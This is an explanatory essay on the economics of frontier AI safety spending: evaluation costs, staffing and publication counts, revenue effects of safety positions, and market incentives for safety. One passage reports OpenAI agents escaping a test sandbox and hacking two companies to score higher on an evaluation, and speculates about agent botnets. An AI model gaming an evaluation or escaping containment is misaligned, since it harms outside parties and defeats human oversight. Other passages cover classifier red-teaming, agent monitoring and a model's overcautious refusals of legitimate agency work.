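### What an evaluation costs

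The compute for a single test can be very cheap. In one example from the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them, for under $50 in some runs. Some runs cost more, and a tester also has to design the task, build a secure place to run it and interpret the results.

Tests on people are probably much more expensive than automated ones. A human uplift trial measures how much better people perform a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with a model's help. For illustration, suppose that 60 participants each spend 40 hours on laboratory work, at $150 an hour for pay and supervision. The trial would cost $360,000, not counting the laboratory or the scientists who analyse the results. A developer might therefore prefer to run thousands of automated tests, even though a trial with people gives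 more direct evidence of what a novice could do.

Automation can also save a lot of time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. Both attacked three generations of classifiers using the same eight questions. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

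This is encouraging evidence that some evaluations will become cheaper, and Anthropic judged the automated findings more substantial overall. However, all the questions concerned one type of safeguard against one type of misuse. A system that is excellent at getting past a classifier may do little to help testers discover whether a model conceals its objectives, because they have no simple measure of success for that task.

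Anthropic ran the comparison on classifiers that were already in use, so it didn't have to hold back a product. A test that must finish before release can cost far more than its direct expenses. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day. If keeping a new model off the market reduced revenue by only 1 percent, a three-week delay would cost the company about $39 million. Evaluation expenses don't include this lost revenue, although it could easily be the main reason managers want a shorter test.

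Security also has a hidden expense, because it can slow research. Anthropic has built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, including some of the groundwork for cutting them off from outside networks. Most of the effort went into finding out how much this would reduce productivity. If security checks slowed every researcher by 5 percent, most of the expense of the checks would be lost research, which would not appear in the company's safety budget.

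Spending can also fall for good reasons. Anthropic tried an additional review to check that its training data matched the principles it wants Claude to follow. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. That was probably sensible, provided that the existing checks work, although it looks like a small cut to safety on any measure of inputs.

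### Counting safety staff

Bloomberg columnist Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner carries perhaps 250 to 400 passengers. Olson based the comparison on a rough estimate of the companies' staffing, and argued that investment in safety roles looked negligible beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

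Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of three, the number of people working on safety would still be small for an industry whose leaders warn of catastrophe. But job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work. Anthropic writes that many of its safety goals require people from many departments to coordinate. An engineer who makes model weights harder to steal may appear in a staff list under infrastructure, and a lawyer who works on data retention would appear under legal. The estimate could also be too high, since a researcher on a safety team may spend half the year making the product more pleasant to use.

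AI is also taking over work that would once have required staff. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026, and a monitoring system had blocked about one in every 47,000 actions. Another system reviews the agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. A few people could read 50 transcripts, so a headcount would capture very little of this monitoring. However, if the automated systems miss something important, few people are in a position to notice.

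Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has staffing and budget data on organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Roles devoted to AI governance grew by 17 percent in 2025, and 48 percent of respondents said budget constraints were an obstacle to responsible AI. Because the data covers such a broad group, it can't be used to estimate what frontier developers spend on safety. A bank that hires someone to check its loan software, for example, adds to the growth in governance roles but does no research on the safety of frontier models.

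The report helps explain why outsiders have to guess how much developers spend on safety. Nearly all leading developers publish capability test scores, but few publish scores for safety and responsibility. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. Compute was among the subjects with major gaps in disclosure.

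### Counting publications

Published research is easier to observe than staff or money. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of research outputs from three developers. Finke used an AI model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

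| Developer | Outputs counted | Period | Trend in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | From 2023 | Rising slightly |

Finke was most surprised by Anthropic's decline and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from 2023. Finke also suggested that the decline may have occurred because the people who build products such as Claude Code began to publish more. If a company publishes 10 safety posts each year while its other posts increase from 10 to 30, the safety share falls from 50 to 25 percent without any reduction in safety research.

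More seriously, readers of the post found that the count had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where much of Anthropic's safety work appears. Finke accepted the criticism and said a second version would be needed. Until someone corrects the count, the downward trend is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety effort has declined, even as a proportion of its research.

Google DeepMind's figure has the opposite problem. The company publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini language models, and each such paper lowers the safety share. Finke thought, though, that Google DeepMind's index of papers gave a better picture of researchers' time than the other companies' blogs. Finke had also heard from safety researchers there who seemed to have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. That is second-hand, but it matters because the count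 misses any safety work that a company keeps private.

The samples are also small, and the 90 percent confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a firm ranking. Each item counts equally, whether it took one person an afternoon or 30 people a year.

Another commenter objected that counting publications could not answer the question. Developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better frontier model, but many are willing to publish safety research, including some that is commercially useful. Finke replied that successful results ought to appear eventually, perhaps after six months. The commenter disagreed, and commercial incentives make the commenter's view more plausible, because a method that makes training 20 percent cheaper is worth much more to a developer if nobody else has it. Keeping such methods secret makes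 safety look like a larger part of a developer's work than it is.

### Why the measures disagree

The same safety programme can look like a small or large part of a developer's research, depending on what one counts. A hypothetical developer has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety and use 6 percent of its R&D compute. In a year, the safety researchers complete 40 projects and publish 30 of them. The other 900 researchers complete 360 projects and also publish 30, because the rest are trade secrets. Safety therefore accounts for 6 percent of R&D compute, 10 percent of research staff and 50 percent of publications.

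Safety's share of spending would be closest to the lowest of these figures. Suppose each researcher costs $1 million a year and the company spends $20 billion a year on R&D compute. Safety would then cost $100 million in salaries and $1.2 billion in compute, which is 6.2 percent of the $21 billion total. When compute costs this much more than salaries, safety's share of spending is close to its share of compute. Headcount still matters because researchers have to come up with the experiments, and a company can add compute within a quarter more easily than it can train a hundred good researchers.

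A developer's safety share also depends on which total is used. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute when customers use its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, whereas before 2026 OpenAI generally did not. Suppose two developers do the same things, each spending $300 million on safety, and each has cloud partners whose customers use $2 billion of compute. If one pays for that compute and spends $10 billion in total, its safety share is 3 percent. If the other doesn't pay for it and spends $8 billion, its share is 3.75 percent. Using R&D compute as the total avoids this problem because it excludes the chips that serve customers.

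The hardest question is how to classify work that makes a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition so that governments or companies could limit the compute used for capabilities. Because companies might relabel projects to avoid the limit, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

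Those rules make sense for slowing AI development, but they would give a misleading safety budget. A project that needs ten excellent researchers and hardly any chips would add almost nothing to the total. A developer that wanted to impress the public would have the opposite incentive and might count every improvement in reliability as safety. Anthropic's narrow definition is closer to the first approach, which makes the 6 percent more credible as a minimum but less useful as an estimate of the whole safety budget. It would be fairest for developers to publish a separate line for work that serves both purposes, so that readers could choose whether to include it.

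Even with an agreed definition, outsiders would still have to rely on the developer's word. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI R&D, safety R&D and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm both that the chips they could see were being used as the company claimed and that the company had no others. Without the second check, a developer could make its safety share look larger by running capability experiments on undeclared chips.

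An audit of compute could not show whether the research was any good. One reader told Finke that none of these companies was doing safety work that could prevent the technology from killing everyone, and that the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams. This view is extreme and depends on a very pessimistic judgement of current methods, but it is a legitimate objection to measuring safety by the size of a safety budget. Spending $400 million on methods that fail when models become more capable would buy little protection.

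Anthropic has said it will embed outside evaluators from several organisations. They will monitor measurements such as the 6 percent and have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. An evaluator who depends on the developer for income may hesitate to contradict it. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal by December 15, 2026 on how to fund such evaluators and protect their independence.

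## When does safety work pay for itself?

A developer recovers the cost of safety work when it brings in revenue or prevents a loss. Such work might make a product more reliable, win customers' trust, prevent accidents and lawsuits, help the developer get permission to release a model, or attract good staff. The evidence for these benefits varies widely and is strongest where the customers who pay for a model are also the people who would be affected if it failed.

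### A more reliable product

The clearest case of safety research becoming a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings that Anthropic defended as safety research in 2023. It began as an answer to a safety problem. People often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do, and a machine that pursues a badly written goal may do harm. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017), including Amodei and Leike, asked a person to compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised what the model predicted the person would like. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

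OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for a full-sized model took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models the default for its paying developers in January 2022 and used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

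This was an excellent investment for OpenAI, but it is a single case, and people remember it because it worked. The method made models better at doing what paying users asked, but research into whether a future model might conceal its objectives has no comparable group of buyers. The benefit also spread well beyond the companies that paid for the research, since any developer could read the 2017 paper and use the method.

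Safeguards can also make a product less useful. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes how the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and the judge saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. But a smaller customer might not get that much attention and could switch to a rival, so a refusal filter sells well only if it rarely interferes with legitimate work.

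### Do business buyers pay for trust?

Some business buyers say they care about safety when they choose a model. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2024) surveyed 600 technology decision-makers at American companies. Among the reasons for switching models, 46 percent cited security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent expanded capabilities. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that safety sells. The question also combined safety with security, so a bank worried about leaking its customers' data would choose the same answer as one worried about biological weapons. The first worry is probably much more common among banks.

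Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, based on a smaller survey, found that only 11 percent of respondents had changed suppliers in the previous year, and concluded that performance drove switching. Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving market, and neither measured how much extra buyers would pay for a safer model. Their results are consistent with safety being a minimum requirement that suppliers must meet to be considered but gain little by exceeding.

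Dubach (2026) similarly argues in *Two Anthropics* that safety has become a constraint on Anthropic rather than a lasting competitive advantage, because it brings legal exposure, slows some products and reduces the number of customers the company can serve. He writes that Anthropic's contracts in regulated industries were decided by a "procurement bake-off", in which buyers compare competing products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have safety frameworks structured like Anthropic's, so having one no longer distinguishes a bidder.

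His argument explains why an advantage in trust might not last, but Anthropic's sales make the constraint look lighter than he suggests. He put its annualised revenue at roughly $10 billion in May 2026, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) had already reported more than $19 billion in March. A company can still grow quickly despite a constraint.

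Anthropic's weaker third quarter supports Dubach's view that buyers mainly compare products. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were worse in practice relative to rivals', noting that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention on Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Keeping customers' prompts can help a developer detect misuse, but it deters some customers because of their privacy rules. Anthropic kept its reputation for safety between June and September, so if Mowshowitz is right about the cause, that reputation was not enough to make up for weaker products.

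### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is a rare test of how customers respond when a developer accepts a loss to keep a safety position. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use already limited the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the department asked in autumn 2025 to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

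Keeping the limits cost almost nothing from the safety budget. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its models. The dispute is therefore evidence of how a safety position affects sales, but only indirect evidence of whether safety research or testing pays for itself.

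There was an indirect link, because Amodei told the department that, based on Claude's training and testing, Anthropic did not consider the model safe for these uses. A test that finds a model unreliable can cost the developer a sale, and that loss is easier to see than the far more costly disaster the test may have prevented.

#### What Anthropic lost

AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* summarises the losses that executives described to the courts in March:

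| Effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in expected annual public-sector revenue | $150 million (from over $500 million to about $350 million) |
| Deals that two financial firms would not close without a right to cancel | $80 million |
| Deal paused | $15 million |
| Reduction in a $10 million deal | $5 million |

Anthropic was asking for protection from the government's actions at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage, but some effects were real. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

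The larger figures are forecasts of what would happen if the blacklisting took full effect. Anthropic told the court that it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expected the company to miss out on tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the following years. The judge blocked the government's measures on March 26, less than a month after they began, so these forecasts were never properly tested. But the injunction did not require the department to keep buying from Anthropic, and in June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026).

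Anthropic still gave no total in October. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's prospectus as saying it "may experience material revenue losses". The risk remained because the September appeal ruling described in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) kept the company out of military contracts.

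#### What it gained

On February 28, a day after the president's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store. According to an article republished by LightSource, the dispute helped Anthropic's brand with consumers. But downloads of a free app bring in no money by themselves. To replace $150 million a year, Anthropic would need 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month, before counting the cost of serving them. Nobody outside the company knows how many subscribers it gained.

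The dispute probably explains little of Anthropic's revenue growth. Bloomberg reported that annualised revenue had reached $9 billion at the end of 2025, roughly $14 billion a few weeks before the dispute came to a head, and over $19 billion by March 3, only four days after the president's order. The same article, republished by LightSource, describes Claude Code, a tool for programmers, as one of the company's fastest-growing products. By June, annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. The $150 million of expected public-sector revenue that Anthropic said it had lost was about 0.3 percent of that, so the company could easily afford the loss, whether or not it gained anything in return.

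It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the limits themselves. The government had accepted them for two years, during which it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its models. The judge concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, and that the department could have chosen another supplier instead. If that is right, most of the loss may have come from Anthropic's public statements, and a developer that insisted on the same limits but kept quiet might have lost little beyond the department's own business.

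### Accidents and lawsuits

Most accidents that reach the courts or the newspapers cost little compared with a frontier developer's safety budget. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its website's chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, a study of 600 organisations, put the average cost of a breach at $4.4 million. At that average, safety research costing $240 million a quarter, the lower of the earlier estimates for Anthropic, would have to prevent more than 50 breaches every quarter to pay for itself.

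Cheap precautions are easier to justify. In the IBM study, 13 percent of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. It is hard to know how much such controls help without a comparison with organisations that had no breach. But they cost far less than a research programme, so preventing even one breach might cover the expense.

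A few incidents have been expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after a promotional demonstration of its Bard chatbot included a false statement about a space telescope. The loss was a fall in the share price rather than an expense for Alphabet, and investors were also worried that Microsoft was ahead in AI search. A fact-checker could have prevented the mistake in minutes, so the incident is better evidence for checking advertisements carefully than for a larger research budget.

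The commercial case for a large safety budget therefore depends mainly on rare and very large losses, which are also the hardest to estimate. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to prevent one, but a company can lose no more than it has, however many other people are harmed.

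### How much would a profit-seeking firm spend?

In the Air Canada case, the company that used the chatbot paid for its mistake. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market that works like this. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The model makes the firms' work cheaper, but it sometimes gives bad advice or insults a customer. Each firm bears the cost of its own accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation, and the provider bears none directly. Everyone maximises profit, and decisions happen in this order:

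1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Economists solve such a model backwards. Each firm chooses its safety training based on how safety would affect its profits in the final stage. The provider anticipates all of this when it makes its decision at the start.

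#### The firm's choice

A firm wants to minimise the sum of its expected losses from accidents and its spending on preventing them. In Tsoy's simplified version, the expected loss is bA/k^β and the cost of prevention is λk, where:

- k is the amount of safety training behind the firm's model, measured in training examples;
- b is the extra cost that accidents add to each unit of the firm's output when the model has had only its basic safety training;
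- A is the amount of profit the firm loses for each dollar added to its cost per unit, which is larger in a larger market;
- β (beta) measures how easily the model learns to be safe, so that a higher β means accidents fall faster as training increases;
- λ (lambda) is the cost of each training example.

One more example reduces the expected loss by βbA/k^(1+β) and costs λ. The firm should keep adding examples until these amounts are equal, which gives

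k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Firms therefore want more safety training when accidents are expensive or the market is large, and less when training examples are expensive. The formula gives the total level of safety a firm wants, including what the provider's training contributes. If a firm wants the equivalent of 10,000 examples and the provider's training is worth 4,000 to it, the firm adds 6,000. If the provider's training is worth 10,000 or more, the firm adds nothing.

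Suppose β = 1, the provider has done nothing useful, and spending k million dollars leaves the firm with an expected loss of 100/k million dollars. With spending in millions of dollars, λ is 1 and bA is 100, so the best choice is k = √100 = 10, or $10 million.

| Safety spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| $8 million | $12.5 million | $20.5 million |
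| $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $12.5 million | $8 million | $20.5 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |

An eleventh million would reduce the expected loss by only about $0.9 million, so a firm interested only in profit would not spend it. It would accept a remaining expected loss of $10 million, even though it knows how to halve that loss. If a court decision doubled the cost of accidents, making the expected loss $200/k million, the most profitable safety budget would rise by about 41 percent, to about $14 million.

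The total cost hardly changes near the best choice. It is only half a million dollars higher if the firm spends $8 million or $12.5 million instead of $10 million. Since no real company knows its expected losses precisely enough to distinguish between these budgets, two honest managers could make an equally good commercial case for budgets that differ by half.

#### Why the provider may spend too little

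The provider gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model, and it has to share that gain with them. Suppose it could spend $8 million on training that would save each of four firms $3 million, or $12 million in total. The training is worthwhile for the industry as a whole, but if bargaining gives the provider half of those savings, it receives only $6 million in higher fees and loses $2 million. The firms would be better off if they funded the training jointly, but in the bargaining model each firm negotiates alone, after the provider has already spent the money.

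The provider's return also depends on the type of fee. A firm that pays for each unit of text the model processes has higher production costs, so it produces less, which reduces the total gain from a safer model. A flat subscription avoids this loss. If five firms sell very similar products (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and have the same bargaining power as the provider, then by Tsoy's formulas the provider collects about half of the gain from its safety work under subscriptions, but only about a third under usage fees.

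Competition leads each firm to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. However, more competition also leaves each firm with less profit to protect, which can reduce total safety work.

#### Limits of the model

Tsoy's model covers frequent, relatively minor errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, because researchers can measure how such errors decline with more training. It excludes catastrophic risk, and nobody has similar data to estimate how much a million dollars of research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The model is therefore a reasonable way to think about a travel agency's chatbot, but Anthropic can't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing biological attacks.

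Tsoy's model also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, which the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contradict. Several real developers also compete with one another, and most sell directly to the public under their own names, so an accident damages their reputations much more than it would damage the reputation of the provider in Tsoy's model. In those respects, Tsoy may underestimate how much a provider would choose to spend.

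### Permission to release

Some safety work pays for itself because a developer can't sell a product without it. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with dangerous abilities in cybersecurity. In June 2026, the company released Fable 5, which has the same underlying design, to the general public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, its safeguards sent high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell its best technology to millions of people instead of a small group.

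On the earlier rough estimate of $400 million a quarter, classifiers would cost Anthropic about $1.6 billion a year, or only about 3 percent of its annualized revenue in June. Selling a frontier model to the public could easily bring in more than the classifiers cost. But Anthropic was largely following its own rules. A less careful developer could release a similar model without the classifiers and save the money, so the safeguards are a necessary cost of selling the model only if governments or important customers insist on them.

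#### The June withdrawal

On June 12 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*), and Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days.

Fable's safeguards did not protect it from the order, and it is unclear whether better ones would have. If officials were worried about what the models could do in foreign hands, stronger testing or a reliable way of checking users' nationality might have persuaded them not to issue the order, or at least let Anthropic keep serving its American customers. But Fortune (2026) reports that some industry insiders and policy experts saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon.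 If they were right, spending more on safety would not have prevented the order, and never objecting to the Pentagon's terms might have protected the company better.

Anthropic hasn't published the cost of the withdrawal, but a rough estimate is possible. Annualised revenue of $47 billion is about $129 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. Most customers could presumably switch to an older Claude model, so suppose Anthropic lost 10 percent of its revenue, or about $245 million. That is around the lower estimate for a quarter's safety research compute. Whether more testing would have paid for itself depends almost entirely on how the government makes its decisions. If an extra $50 million of testing would have reduced the chance of such an order from 50 to 20 percent, it would have saved about $73 million on average, more than it cost. If the order was political and the testing would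 have reduced the chance only from 50 to 45 percent, the expected saving would have been $12 million, and the testing would have lost money.

Investors were another possible concern. A FutureSearch forecaster estimated that the order reduced the chance of Anthropic pricing its share offering by May 21, 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. The forecaster expected the delay to come more from having to explain to investors that the government could switch off the company's top product than from lost customers. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but the legal risk remains. Business Standard notes the company's warning that similar government actions could happen again.

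### Recruitment

A good reputation for safety may help a developer hire researchers, who are among the most expensive and sought-after workers in any industry. Anthropic began this way, when roughly fourteen researchers, by Dubach's count, followed Amodei out of OpenAI. Leike, a senior researcher, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 at least partly because it had not given his team the compute he thought it needed. He joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, the same month.

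SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, reported in its *State of Talent Report 2025* that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. Safety may be one reason, but Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, and some engineers may have preferred its products or managers. Competitors can also attract people with money. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

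The Pentagon dispute gave Anthropic another chance to appeal to researchers. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. They had some sympathy with Anthropic's position, or at least with its right to express it, but signing a court document doesn't show that they would apply to work there.

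A developer that recruits people with promises about safety has a commercial reason to keep those promises, because the recruits are likely to notice if the work is underfunded. But a larger safety budget might not have kept Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, because his complaint was about competitive pressure.

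## Why might profit fund too little safety work, or the wrong kind?

A developer's most profitable safety budget may be much smaller than the one that would be best for everybody. Economists usually attribute the gap to harm to outsiders, losses too large for the company to pay, research that rivals can copy, buyers who can't check what they are getting, and races in which a company that delays loses the market. Some of these explanations fit frontier developers much better than others do.

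### Harm to outsiders

In the earlier example based on Tsoy's model, a firm that spent $k million on safety had a remaining expected loss of $100/k million, and it did best to spend $10 million. Suppose that whenever an accident costs the firm a dollar, it also costs outsiders three. The firm then bears only a quarter of the harm, and the total expected loss is $400/k million. The firm's own expected loss is unchanged, so it still spends $10 million. But spending $20 million would minimize the sum of safety spending and everyone's expected losses (k = √400 = 20).

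| Safety spending | Firm's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Total cost to the firm | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | $25 million | $40 million |

The larger budget would cost the firm $5 million and save outsiders $15 million. Both sides would gain if the outsiders paid the firm $6 million to adopt it. But people can't know in advance which of them an engineered virus might infect, so the potential victims can't negotiate with the firm.

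The budget falls more slowly than the firm's share of the harm. With these numbers, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm spends half of what society would want, and one that bears a hundredth spends a tenth. The shortfall is larger if safety is harder to achieve. When β, the measure of how easily a model learns to be safe, is 0.5 instead of 1, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm spends about 40 percent of what society would want.

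One developer's testing has already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident also affected OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said it forced the company to pause its own model training.

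Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's pause suggests that developers do react to harm they cause to others, but reacting afterwards is of little use if the first serious failure is catastrophic.

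Outsiders also benefit from AI, which weakens the argument for some kinds of safety work. If a new model would help researchers find a treatment, patients lose out when the developer delays it for more tests. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The case for spending more than profit would justify is therefore clearest for precautions that require money but cause little delay, such as a classifier that runs alongside the model, while a long delay needs stronger evidence of danger.

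### Losses larger than the company

A court could make the developer pay for the harm it does to others, which would give the developer a reason to spend the full $20 million. But a company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell named this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986.

For example, suppose the whole $400/k million comes from one possible accident that would do $80 billion of damage. The developer is legally liable for all of it but owns only $20 billion. It can lose at most a quarter of the damage, so it goes back to spending $10 million, which leaves a 1 in 2,000 chance of the accident. Spending $20 million would reduce the chance to 1 in 4,000. If the possible damage rose to $160 billion, the developer would still lose only $20 billion, so it would have no financial reason to spend more.

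*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion claim, which Trout took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could. He thought many of the start-ups would go bankrupt, with Anthropic as a possible exception if its investors remained confident. His assessment of Anthropic is out of date, because Mowshowitz calculated that the company held $131 billion in October 2026, more than six times the amount of such a claim.

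If the botnet that Amodei describes caused $400 billion in damage, a developer with $131 billion could pay for only about a third of it. By the same formula, that developer would spend about 57 percent as much on safety as society would want. Most of Anthropic's money is also intended for compute, so the company may have much less by the time of an accident.

Trout concluded, to his surprise, that limited assets were not the industry's main problem. The simple theory covers only a company's current assets, but a bankrupt developer also loses its future profits, and investors valued Anthropic's future at about a trillion dollars. He asks whether Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. His gut feeling is that they would not. This is only an intuition, and Trout works for a company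 that insures AI, though it did not fund his research. Still, it seems unlikely that people who expect to transform the world economy think much about bankruptcy.

Amodei wants developers to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because "the incentives do not line up". Liability is least adequate for the largest catastrophes, since nobody could pay the damages and there might be no functioning court to hear the case.

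### Research that rivals can copy

Economists call it a spillover when knowledge that one company pays for also benefits others. Trout expects large spillovers from safety research because it consists mostly of ideas and software, which are cheap to copy once the developer has paid for the work.

A developer may delay safety research that would pay for itself, in the hope that a rival will publish it first. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would save the developer $12 million, a gain of $2 million. If there is an even chance that a rival will publish the same method within a year, waiting is worth an average of $6 million (half of the $12 million saving), minus the cost of anything that goes wrong in the meantime. If every developer makes the same calculation, none of them will start the project.

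This argument is weak for small improvements to a company's own product, such as refinements of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the company can keep the details secret. It is much stronger for new science. Trout notes that many experts doubt that small refinements will be enough for more powerful systems, and that some want to build AI that researchers could formally verify to be safe. Such work might take years and may well fail. If it succeeded, the method would be valuable to every developer, including those that contributed nothing.

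If the developer kept its safety research secret, it would keep more of the gain, but rivals' models would remain as dangerous as before. Amodei hopes instead for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a developer publishes its safety methods so that competitors will adopt them. Each adoption helps a competitor, so a company would count it as a success only if it cared about the public and not just about profit.

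### Buyers who can't check

Suppose a hospital would pay an extra $100,000 a year for a safer model, but it can't tell which suppliers are careful. It thinks half of them are, so it offers any supplier an extra $50,000. A careful supplier that spends $70,000 per customer on safety loses $20,000, while a careless one keeps the whole $50,000. The careful suppliers eventually cut back or leave, the hospital notices no model is safer than any other, and it stops offering anything extra. The economist George Akerlof described this process in the used-car market in 1970.

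Buyers can check some aspects of safety. Trout points out that anyone can look up how often a popular chatbot makes things up, and that reviewers quickly report unreliable code. For these failures, competition alone should produce a good deal of safety work. Business customers have more trouble judging what might happen after they build a model into hundreds of processes. Suppliers can reassure them with promises that would be expensive for a careless company to keep. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims.

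Customers can learn very little about a developer's risk of a rare disaster from its track record. If one developer has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the first will get through five years without one about 95 percent of the time and the second about 99.5 percent. A customer who sees five clean years from both can barely tell which is safer.

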